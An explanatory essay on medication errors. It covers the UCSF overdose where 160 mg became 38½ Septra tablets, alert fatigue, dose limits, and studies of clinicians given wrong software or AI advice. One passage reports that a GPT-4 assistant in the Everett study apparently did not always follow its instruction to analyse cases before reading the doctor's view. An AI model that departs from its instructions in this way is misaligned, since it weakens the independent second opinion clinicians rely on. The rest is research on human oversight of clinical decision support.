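The boy had a rare genetic disease that affects the immune system and the bowel, and he was in hospital for a colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day. After the overdose he became anxious and mildly confused and complained of tingling so strong that he felt "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Hours later he had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He spent about an extra week in intensive care and survived.

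### How 160 became 6,160

Septra combines two drugs, and doctors state the dose as the amount of one of them, trimethoprim. Each of the boy's tablets contained 160 mg. Because children's doses often depend on weight, the order screen accepted entries either in milligrams or in milligrams per kilogram. With the second unit, the software multiplied the entry by the patient's weight. The boy weighed about 85 pounds, or 38.6 kg, according to *The Patient*, a chapter of Wachter's book. The doctor typed 160 while the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram:

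**160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg**

**6,176 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.6 tablets**

Rounded to the nearest half tablet, that is 38½ tablets, or 6,160 mg. The number of tablets matches the boy's weight in kilograms because this slip always multiplies the intended dose by the patient's weight. For a newborn weighing 3 kg, the same slip would cause a threefold overdose, which is much harder to spot.

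Accounts differ on why the screen was set to the wrong unit. According to Salber, in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, a pharmacist had asked the doctor to change her original order to make the dose 160 mg, and the software kept that order's unit, milligrams per kilogram. EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, instead describes a default of milligrams per kilogram for children under 40 kg. Both could be true if the default set the unit of the first order and the software carried it over to the second. In that case, the overdose might not have happened if the boy had weighed 40 kg instead of 38.6 kg.

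If Salber is right, the error arose while staff were correcting a much smaller problem. UCSF's current guideline, *Pediatric Antimicrobial Dosing at Benioff Children's Hospitals*, recommends 5 mg/kg for mild and moderate infections, up to a maximum of 160 mg. For this boy, 5 mg/kg comes to 193 mg, which isn't a whole number of tablets. If the first order was for that amount, it was 33 mg too high, and the attempt to correct it produced an order that was 6,000 mg too high.

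### What each person and machine had to go on

The doctor saw the number she had meant to type, then an overdose warning, which she closed. According to EyeWorld, which draws on Wachter's book, she had dozens of unfinished tasks and assumed the warning was another clinically unimportant one. Colleagues had also advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports that the software did not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, and MedCity News repeats a description of the alert as "a model of bad design".

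The pharmacist also received an overdose warning and closed it. Wachter writes that the pharmacist shared a room the size of a motorhome with three other pharmacists, and that staff there dealt with constant warnings about other drugs. The pharmacy had asked for 160, and the new order contained 160. According to Seegert, Wachter's explanation is that staff saw the number they expected and did not notice that the unit was wrong.

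The order then went to a $7 million robot, which packed the tablets. Wachter thinks a technician counting them out from a jar would have stopped halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. That seems likely, but people can handle an absurd quantity without noticing the error. AHRQ describes a nurse who misread an order for 800 mg of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, as 8,000 mg. The nurse took 32 vials from three dispensing machines and needed two drip bags to hold the dose. The patient died minutes after the infusion.

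The last person to check the dose was a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar ward. She had given Septra only as a liquid or through a drip, according to EyeWorld, so she had little idea how many tablets were normal. The dose still seemed odd to her. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. She also knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved the order. When she scanned the first tablet, the screen showed that 38 more were due.

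Salber reports that the boy's mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, so he had his own reason not to object.

### Matching the order and questioning the order

The barcode scanner worked as designed. It checks only whether the tablets in the nurse's hand match the order, which prevents mistakes such as giving a patient the wrong drug, but not mistakes in the order itself. If the nurse had given the boy the single tablet he needed, the scanner would have shown an incomplete dose.

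| Check | What it compared | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's overdose warning | The order with normal doses | Reading the warning, or multiplying 160 by the boy's weight |
| Pharmacist's overdose warning | The order with normal doses | Comparing the order with the boy's usual dose at home |
| Dispensing robot | The tablets packed with the order | A maximum number of tablets per dose |
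| Nurse's barcode scan | The tablets given with the order | A call to the pharmacy, or asking his mother about his usual dose |

Only the two warnings checked whether the order made sense, and staff had dismissed both before the robot packed any tablets. After that, the machines could only check that staff were carrying out the order accurately.

Wachter counts about five or six chances to catch the mistake. If five checks each caught 90% of errors independently, only one error in 100,000 would get past all of them. But if the first reviewer caught 90% and everyone afterwards trusted that reviewer, one in ten would get through. This case was closer to the second situation, because the nurse took the earlier approvals as evidence that the dose was right.

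Wachter told GBH that people defer to technology because they are used to it "being righter than we are". This explanation fits the nurse, who made a commission error by following the software's wrong dose despite her doubts. It fits the doctor and the pharmacist less well, since they rejected correct advice when they closed the warnings. Telling staff to trust the software less might have helped the nurse, but it would not have made the doctor read the warning.

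A single accident can't show how often reviewers make either mistake, or how many other overdoses the same warnings stopped at UCSF that month. Experiments that give reviewers deliberately wrong advice can measure how often they make each mistake.

### What the hospital changed

UCSF fired none of the staff involved and chose to discuss the case publicly. According to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), UCSF's own investigators blamed a combination of complicated ordering software, a nurse working on an unfamiliar ward, distractions in the pharmacy, too many alerts and a culture in which staff hesitated to speak up. Seegert reports that the hospital then changed the software and its internal procedures, but doesn't list the changes. Wachter also called for a rule that anyone who doubts an order can stop the process without being penalised.

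Medication errors continued after these changes. *Medication Error Reduction*, a later internal proposal by Willoughby and Nguyen, describes medication and fluid errors as the most commonly reported incidents at UCSF's children's hospitals. That doesn't mean the changes failed, since staff who feel safe admitting mistakes will report more of them.

### Why staff dismiss so many warnings

Wachter says in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that UCSF's software showed about 30,000 warnings to doctors and 160,000 to pharmacists in one month. The pharmacists' total averages one warning every 16 seconds, day and night. If each took ten seconds to read and close, pharmacists would spend about 440 hours a month on them, nearly the full working time of three people.

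This helps explain why staff in many hospitals dismiss most warnings. The dismissal rates given in the first section range from 46% to 96%, partly because hospitals choose to display different warnings. A hospital that warns doctors about every slight drug interaction will have a higher dismissal rate than one that warns them only about dangerous doses, even if the doctors are equally careful.

Researchers sometimes ask experts to judge whether each dismissal was appropriate. This is more informative than the dismissal rate, but it can also mislead. Suppose one warning in 1,000 concerns a dangerous order. Pharmacists who closed all 160,000 warnings in a month without reading them would be right 99.9% of the time, but would let 160 dangerous orders through. To judge whether the warnings work, a hospital needs to know what share of the dangerous orders staff stopped.

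Some dismissed warnings do matter. AHRQ summarises a study of antibiotic prescriptions for which prescribers had overridden an alert. The investigators found that these prescriptions were associated with dosing errors, and that many of the overdoses reached patients and caused symptoms. They also found useless alerts and removed some of them. *Alert Fatigue* notes that few studies have measured the harm done when staff stop paying attention to alerts.

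Requiring a reason for overriding an alert doesn't necessarily make people think about it. One eye specialist told EyeWorld that a recurring alert about eye drops requires a written justification, and that the answer is always "Benefit outweighs risk". The specialist could ask the hospital's software staff to turn the alert off, but that takes far more effort than clicking through it. Another doctor in the article worries about missing a real drug allergy because closing alerts has become a habit.

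A hospital can also require staff to consult someone before they override a serious warning, but staff may not follow the rule. CRICO's *10-fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a patient who died after a tenfold overdose of digoxin, a heart drug. Hospital policy required the pharmacist to check the dose with the prescriber before overriding the alert, but the pharmacist did not. Several nurses then failed to question the dose. CRICO, which insures Harvard's teaching hospitals, suggests that hospitals consider requiring two people to sign off any dose above the recommended amount. This helps only if the second person works out the dose independently, which the nurse in San Francisco did not do.

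### The Strom trial: a warning that was hard to dismiss

If staff close warnings too easily, a hospital can make them harder to close. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, published in 2010. Their warning appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the drug in Septra, which strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding. The warning was almost a hard limit. Clinicians could not click past it and usually had to call the pharmacy to go ahead.

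The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new near-block warning or to the hospitals' standard practice. They counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded successfully to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the near-block group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the standard-practice group. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, gives matching totals and percentages.

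The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the near-block group had not received one of the two drugs when they needed it. The combination is a bad idea for most patients, but some need both drugs at once, and a clinician can allow for the interaction by lowering the warfarin dose and testing the INR more often.

It isn't clear how much harm the delays did. According to Penn Medicine's announcement, none of the four patients came to harm. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". He may have meant the delays themselves, or the two accounts may conflict.

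Compared with standard practice, the block led to about 85 extra successful responses, or about 21 for each delayed treatment. On those numbers, it did more good than harm unless the average delay was at least 21 times as harmful as the average order it stopped. That is possible, because most patients who take both drugs for a few days don't have a serious bleed, while a patient with a dangerous infection may get much worse without the antibiotic. The trial can't settle the question, because it measured orders rather than bleeding, and a clinician could still reorder the drug after ten minutes.

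The ethics board's decision was reasonable, but four delays don't prove that hard limits are harmful in general. The block applied to a drug combination that is sometimes appropriate. No patient needs 38½ tablets of Septra at once, so blocking that dose would have delayed almost no legitimate orders.

### Where to put a hard limit

The main argument for a hard limit is that it doesn't depend on a busy person noticing a problem. In San Francisco, even a very generous limit would have prevented the overdose. UCSF's current guideline allows up to 160 mg of trimethoprim per dose for mild and moderate infections and up to 320 mg by mouth for severe ones. The order was for 19 times the higher figure.

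But choosing the limit is harder than it looks from that case. The table shows how three possible limits would apply to three orders for the same 38.6 kg boy. The second order is the guideline's 5 mg/kg dose for a serious infection, and the third is a simple mistake, two tablets instead of one.

| Hard limit per dose | 6,160 mg (the overdose) | 193 mg (correct for a serious infection) | 320 mg (two tablets by mistake) |
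|---|---|---|---|
| 160 mg | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 320 mg | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1,600 mg | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |

The strictest limit catches both errors but also blocks a correct dose for a seriously ill child. The other two don't delay that dose, but they let the double dose through. As with the insulin calculators, a high hard limit blocks almost no correct doses but stops only the most extreme errors. A soft limit can flag the doses in between, as long as it doesn't produce so many warnings that staff stop reading them.

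A single maximum also protects large children better than small ones. At 5 mg/kg, a 4 kg baby should get 20 mg, and a tenfold error gives 200 mg, which is still below the 320 mg limit. The software therefore needs a limit per kilogram as well. Tenfold errors are a danger for children. Patient Safety Solutions describes a child in Britain who received ten times the intended dose of dalteparin, a blood thinner, five times in three days after a junior doctor prescribed it electronically. *Child dies from overdose due to medical error* (Caesar, 2025) reports on a Florida lawsuit, filed in November 2025, which alleges that a misplaced decimal point led to a tenfold overdose of potassium phosphate that killed a two-year-old.

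Even a limit per kilogram fails if the recorded weight is wrong. Suppose a nurse weighs a 10 kg toddler in pounds and enters the result, 22, as kilograms. At 5 mg/kg, the software calculates 110 mg instead of 50 mg. That dose is still 5 mg per recorded kilogram and below every fixed limit in the table, so neither kind of limit stops it. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2025) recommends that emergency departments use only kilograms for weight-based doses, alongside decision support in the ordering software.

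Hospitals that check doses against a range have reported good results. Fortune's *Brainstorm Health Daily* (2017) describes a system that alerts staff ordering a drug for a child if they should change the dose or consult a pharmacist. The hospital reported that it had had no overdoses at the prescribing stage since introducing the system in 2011. This is encouraging, but the count is the hospital's own and excludes errors made when staff prepare or give the drug. It also doesn't show how often the system delayed a correct dose.

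The case against hard limits is strongest for drugs with a wide range of legitimate doses. A patient may need far more than usual because of a rare disease or a research protocol that the people who set the limit didn't consider. A doctor who is sure of the dose may also get around the block by splitting it into two orders, much as some iLet users might announce a meal they don't intend to eat. The record would then show two ordinary doses, and the next reviewer would be less likely to notice the total. If staff know that the software blocks dangerous doses, they may also assume that any dose it allows is safe, as the nurse in San Francisco did with the scanner.

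A hospital can reduce the harm from wrongly blocked orders by giving staff a quick way to get an exception. In the Philadelphia trial, clinicians could call the pharmacy to ask for one, but four patients still waited too long. The person who answers needs the authority to release the drug immediately and enough information about the patient to recognise when the block is right.

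## Experiments that gave prescribers wrong advice

Lyell and colleagues planted errors in the advice that software gave 120 medical students during a prescribing simulation. The software warned about unsafe prescriptions but did not calculate doses. The students were in the last two years of their degrees and would soon do similar work as junior doctors.

Each student worked through nine invented cases, each with a short patient history and a list of three or eight drugs to prescribe. One prescription on each list was unsafe, for instance because the dose was wrong or the drug interacted badly with another. A pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

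In three of the cases, the software correctly flagged the unsafe prescription. In another three, it flagged a safe drug instead and gave no warning about the unsafe one. In the remaining three, the researchers switched the alerts off and told the students. Students could open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screen at any time. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check.

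An omission error in this experiment meant prescribing the unsafe drug. A commission error meant leaving out a safe drug that the patient needed, usually because of a false alert.

| | Alerts off | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drug prescribed | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Safe drug left out | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The percentages in the paper's summary are easy to misread. Wrong decision support increased omission errors by 24.5 to 33.3 percentage points, depending on the type of case, but the summary writes these figures as percentages, so they could be mistaken for relative increases. In the short cases without interruptions, 45.8% of students missed the unsafe drug with the alerts off and 79.2% missed it with wrong alerts. Participants made commission errors in 59.5% to 69.2% of cases with wrong alerts. The summary gives this rate as 51.7% to 65.8%, which is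 actually the difference from the cases without alerts.

The chance of catching an error, *d* in the break-even formula, fell from 51% when students had no software to 22% when they had software that failed to warn them.

But the correct alerts also prevented many errors. Counting both kinds of error, students made about 57 per 100 cases without alerts, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with wrong ones. At those rates, they would make fewer errors with the software than without it as long as it was wrong in less than a third of cases. This calculation counts a missed lethal drug as no worse than a missing painkiller. It also assumes that students would stay equally watchful however reliable the software became.

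Neither longer cases nor interruptions changed how often the wrong alerts misled students. Each interruption was a single task, and the half-finished order was still on the screen afterwards, so wrong alerts could well mislead prescribers more often on a busy ward. The students also had little experience of prescribing, and no patient could come to harm.

### Students who checked the reference

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) used logs from the same experiment to see which students had checked the drug reference. Excluding interrupted cases, students opened it at least once in 64.7% of cases, and 11 of the 120 never opened it. When they did use it, they spent 34% of their time reading it with the alerts off, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct ones.

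Reading less may do no harm when an alert has already explained the problem. Reading less mattered more when the alert was wrong, because the reference was the main way to discover the unsafe drug. Students who followed a false alert had spent 24% of their time reading, while those who didn't make this error had spent 30%.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* argues that less checking very probably caused some of the errors. The alerts almost certainly reduced checking, since every student worked both with and without them. It is less certain that reduced checking led to errors, because students decided for themselves when to check, and those who knew more about drugs may have been better both at choosing what to look up and at understanding it.

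Even after opening the page that described the problem, 35% of students missed the unsafe drug with the alerts off, and 46% missed it with wrong alerts. About 46% followed a false alert after opening a page that contradicted it. Making hospital staff open a reference before confirming would therefore prevent only some of these errors.

### From alerts to doses

Some of the planted errors were wrong doses. Students missed 55 of these with the alerts off and 72 with wrong alerts, while the number of other errors they missed rose from 104 to 205. The missing warnings seem to have had less effect on dose errors, perhaps because students overlooked many wrong doses even with the alerts off. Lyell and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance.

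Reviewing a calculated dose differs from responding to an alert. An alert appears only occasionally, so a prescriber can mistake its absence for approval, whereas a recommended dose appears every time. A drug reference can also show that an alert is false, but no reference gives the right insulin rate for a particular patient at a particular time. Checking a dose from a learned model is therefore likely to be harder than the checking these students did. Their tendency to search less when software was searching for them probably carries over to dosing, but their error rates do not.

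A London simulation tested dose advice from a program called Touchdose, but only good advice. Prescribers enter the drug, the reason for prescribing it and the patient's details, and the program returns a dose. In 2022 and 2023, 20 doctors and four pharmacists each wrote five orders with Touchdose and five with their usual resources. They made errors in 8 of 120 orders with the program and 34 of 120 without it. Large dosing errors, more than 25% outside the recommended range, occurred in 5% of orders with the program and 18% without it.

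The researchers chose uncommon drugs so that prescribers couldn't rely on memory, which probably made the benefit larger than it would be in everyday work. They never deliberately made the program give a wrong dose. But five of the eight remaining errors began when the prescriber failed to pick out the right patient details from the case. The software could not detect this, and the prescriber evidently did not notice the error in the finished order.

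### How far a number pulls the reviewer

A reviewer can also move partway towards a wrong number without accepting it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied this with 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. They did half the images under time pressure. The task was diagnostic, but the answer was a number on a scale, like a dose.

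One common measure of such influence is the weight of advice:

**weight = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)**

Suppose a nurse thinks a patient needs 2 units of insulin an hour, the software recommends 6, and she gives 4. The weight she gave the recommendation is (4 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2) = 0.5. An override log would record that she gave much less than the recommended dose, but not that she had doubled her original dose in response to the recommendation.

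Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced experts' final estimates nearly as much as their own first estimates did. Its influence was greater under time pressure. Moving halfway towards the AI's estimate is sensible if both estimates are equally good and their errors are unrelated. But if the software has used the wrong body weight, a prescriber who first estimated the dose correctly and then moves halfway will give a dose that is off by half the software's error.

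The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases it turned a correct first answer into a wrong one. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

That 7% is close to older figures. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which found that wrong advice overturned correct decisions in 6% to 11% of cases across several medical specialties. They also credit a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera with a pooled estimate that faulty decision support increases the likelihood of a wrong decision by 26%. If this increase is relative, an error rate of 40% would rise to about 50%.

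These figures are lower than the students' results, but they measure something different. When researchers count all decisions, the rate of overturned answers can't exceed the rate of wrong advice. If a system errs in one case in ten, an overturn rate of 7% would mean that prescribers switched to the wrong answer in seven of every ten cases where the advice was wrong.

### Trained doctors and a faulty chatbot

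Current AI systems give fluent explanations, and hospitals may hope that training will teach doctors when to distrust them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

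Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with altered advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20) for reasoning and 18 points for the doctors' first-choice diagnosis. These averages appear to cover all six cases. If they do, and if the harm was confined to the three cases with errors, reasoning scores in those cases fell by about 28 points.

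NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. The faulty advice can't have misled doctors who never looked at it, so its effect on those who did was probably even larger than the overall effect.

Doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from missing the help of right advice rather than from harm done by the errors. The trial also included no untrained doctors, so the training may have reduced the harm, though it clearly did not prevent it.

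Doctors can also benefit little from a model that is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. This may be partly because the doctors did not know how to question the model well. Sánchez rates the evidence on harm from relying on AI as limited, because it comes from single studies or weakly designed ones.

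### A heart-sound AI that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when a good system fails. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then lowered its accuracy from one block of ten recordings to the next.

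The researchers also tested cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers take a deliberate step before they see or accept advice. Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change it. The other half saw the AI's answer first.

Participants' average score fell from 81% in the first block, where the AI was right 90% of the time, to 58% in the last, where it was always wrong. Each recording had only two possible answers, so participants agreed with the AI 42% of the time in the last block. The researchers had also mismatched the sound and the picture in that block, as a clue that something was broken. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline without prompting. When asked directly, 18 said they had noticed one.

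The same participants who followed bad advice when the AI failed made the opposite mistake in the first block, where they rejected some of its correct answers. The AI was right about nine recordings out of ten in that block, so anyone who copied it would have scored 90%. To average 81%, participants must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one error.

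Answering first did not help. In the last block, the answer-first group scored 52% and the other group 65%. Scores varied widely within each group of 24, so this doesn't prove that cognitive forcing is harmful. A simple calculation from the published spread suggests that the true effect in that block could range from a loss of about 27 percentage points to a gain of about 2.

The answer-first group's initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but participants became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI, which would explain why a correct first answer offered so little protection. Someone who hears a murmur has a fairly good reason to reconsider if an apparently excellent system then classifies the recording as normal.

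Participants also got no feedback on whether their answers were right. Staff who dose insulin or warfarin get feedback from the next glucose or INR test. It won't prevent the first bad dose, but it could help them notice a lasting fault much sooner than these participants did. The experiment compressed the whole decline into 40 recordings and always presented the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have played a part.

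### Does answering first ever help?

By contrast, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which physicians were more likely to defer to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. The effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

The two findings are compatible. Forming an opinion first can reduce the AI's influence without making people stick to that opinion when the AI disagrees. Also, deferring less to the AI helps only when its advice is wrong.

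In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to use a customised GPT-4 either from the start or after giving their own diagnosis. They planted no errors in the AI's advice. Doctors who used the AI first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored about 9 points higher, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

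Having doctors answer before they see the advice still helps researchers and hospitals, because it leaves a record of what the advice changed. In the answer-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's comments and fell in 12. Override logs in dosing software can't provide this comparison, because they don't record the dose the reviewer would have given without the software.

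The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. A second opinion is a weaker check when it is formed with knowledge of the first. Dosing software that calculates from blood tests and body weight avoids this problem unless it also takes the clinician's proposed dose as an input.

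### Hiding advice that may be wrong

Software could also withhold doubtful advice. AuriculA, the Swedish warfarin register, already similarly makes no suggestion for patients whose data fail its criteria. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the idea with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians read about patients with acute breathing failure and decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid), steroids or some combination, a task closer to prescribing than those in the other AI studies.

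Every clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. The AI estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, each of which called for one of the treatments. One group saw all of the AI's estimates. For the other group, the researchers hid the wrong estimates, along with a few correct ones, and showed a message that the AI was deferring to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's estimate was wrong or hidden.

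| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Wrong advice hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the advice removed the increase in unneeded treatment but left undertreatment as high as before. The clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that a hidden estimate was not evidence for or against the condition. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, or paid more attention to the conditions with visible estimates.

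The apparent recovery from 50% to 55% is uncertain because Jabbour and colleagues compared each group with the unaided cases but did not compare the groups with each other. The test also favored the method because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and could hide every wrong estimate. Real software would have to predict which of its outputs were wrong, and would miss some.

Clinicians who had used decision support before returned to their unaided accuracy when the wrong advice was hidden, while the others recovered only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. Experience may teach people what a blank means, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate these explanations.

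For a dosing program, the equivalent is a review screen with no recommended dose. Undertreatment could then mean that nobody starts an antibiotic or increases an insulin drip. A blank field is safer than a wrong dose only if the clinician then works out a dose as carefully as they would have without the program.

### Clinicians who ignored wrong advice

Prescribers do not always follow wrong advice. *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* reports a 2025 study of 42 British clinicians who decided whether patients could switch from antibiotics given by drip to tablets. Each worked through 12 cases, some with an AI's recommendation and some without. Many decisions were the same with or without the recommendation, and the clinicians could recognise and ignore incorrect ones.

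These participants were well placed to resist wrong advice. Most were senior doctors, and a third specialised in infectious diseases. They dealt with the question regularly and had the national guidance on switching in front of them. The medical students also had a reference, but they had to open it, find the right drug and work out whether the warning applied.

The study was also too small to rule out a substantial effect of the AI's advice. About 21 people saw each case with the AI and 21 without it, so the study could reliably detect a difference of around 40 percentage points in any one case but could easily miss one of 15. Where the advice had a clear effect, it made clinicians less likely to switch patients from the drip to tablets. Staying on the drip is the cautious choice, so the AI's advice may have influenced clinicians most when it supported a caution they already felt. If dosing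 works the same way, nurses who fear hypoglycaemia would accept an insulin dose that is too low more readily than one that is too high.

Specialists can be even less likely to follow advice. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, practising experts in reading X-rays recorded only two instances in which the AI's feedback would have made them change their minds. These were stated intentions, which may differ from what people do. Such reluctance protects reviewers from bad advice but also prevents them from benefiting from good advice.

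Explanations do not seem to account for the resistance. In the antibiotic study, clinicians opened the AI's explanation only 9% of the time when it was available. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested explanations with actual doses and found that AI advice shifted the dose clinicians chose by about the same amount with or without an explanation. Clinicians' reports of how useful an explanation was also bore no relation to whether it had influenced them, so a hospital can't judge explanations by asking staff whether they like them.

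### Which countermeasures have worked

General warnings have worked least well. They remind reviewers to be careful but don't identify which of a hundred similar recommendations need care. The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment knew that the alerts could be wrong, and the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, yet many in both groups still followed bad advice. Lyell and colleagues also cite older attempts, mostly outside medicine, to reduce automation bias by training people about it, letting them experience failures or prompting them to check. These had little success either.

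Cognitive forcing has had mixed results. It seems most likely to help when a reviewer can form a reliable opinion and has grounds for it, such as a guideline or a known change in the patient's condition. It did not help when participants had to judge an ambiguous sound and believed the system was 96% accurate. None of these diagnostic experiments tested it on doses.

Hiding doubtful advice prevented some overtreatment but led to more undertreatment than when clinicians worked alone. It therefore suits drugs for which too high a dose is far more dangerous than too low a dose, provided that someone still chooses a dose.

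The largest improvement in any of these experiments came from correct alerts, which cut the share of unsafe drugs that students prescribed from 49% to 8%. The students made the decision and the software checked it, the reverse of most dose reviews. Lyell and colleagues recommend that clinicians look for errors as if the software were not there and treat its alerts as a second, independent check. Their results show that this is hard, because the students searched less as soon as the alerts were on.

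## Intensive care doctors shown unsafe AI doses

Doctors can be much better at rejecting wrong doses than the earlier experiments with wrong advice suggest. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) showed 38 intensive care doctors a mix of sensible and dangerous AI doses at the bedside of a mannequin. The doctors said they would stop most of the dangerous doses, but also more than a quarter of the sensible ones.

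The simulated patients had sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Sepsis can lower blood pressure so much that the organs fail. Doctors raise blood pressure with fluid through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that tighten the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood. Too much fluid builds up in the body and can also cause organ failure, while too much vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke.

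Nobody knows the best balance between fluid and vasopressors for treating sepsis. Peake and Macdonald (2026), who report an Australasian trial of early treatment for septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, describe the optimal approach as unknown. A nurse who gives insulin has a glucose target. Doctors treating sepsis have a blood pressure reading, but they can't tell from a good reading whether a different mix would have been better for the patient.

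### The AI Clinician

The simulator study grew out of the AI Clinician, a program that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained to choose both doses (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which series of actions earns the highest reward, in this case survival for 90 days. The program learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients and chooses one of five dose levels for each drug, which gives 25 possible combinations.

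In a separate set of patients, deaths were lowest where doctors' doses happened to match what the program would have recommended. Those doctors had never seen the program's advice, just as the doctors in the RE-LY data had never seen the warfarin model's. Patients who receive unusual doses are also often sicker, so the pattern doesn't prove that following the program would save lives.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, later checked how often the program chose plainly hazardous doses. They defined four hazardous situations, including a maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure and almost no treatment for a patient with very low pressure. The AI Clinician made a hazardous choice at about 2.0% of the decision points in the records, compared with 2.2% for the doctors. Festor and colleagues describe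 the original program as a proof of concept that nobody should use on patients as it stands.

In the treatment records, the doctors themselves had given no vasopressor and little or no fluid 54% of the time when blood pressure was very low. Some of those patients were probably dying and no longer receiving full treatment, and others may have been well enough for the doctor to wait. A rule that classifies such choices as unsafe will therefore be wrong for some patients.

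### A ward round with a fictional AI

Each doctor in the simulator saw six patients. The room had a working monitor, a paper chart, handover notes and a mannequin to examine, and a researcher played the nurse. After assessing each patient, the doctor prescribed hourly rates of fluid and noradrenaline, rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. Senior doctors could ask for a second opinion instead.

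A large screen then showed the AI's doses with four explanations. The doctor prescribed again and could again ask for a senior opinion. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. Because this was a separate question, doctors could disagree with a recommendation without calling it dangerous.

The AI was fictional, and the researchers wrote all its recommendations, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor. They always showed a safe one first to build some trust. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One was a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

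| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations shown | 152 | 76 |
| Doctor would stop the AI's doses | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a senior opinion after seeing the advice | 36% | 57% |
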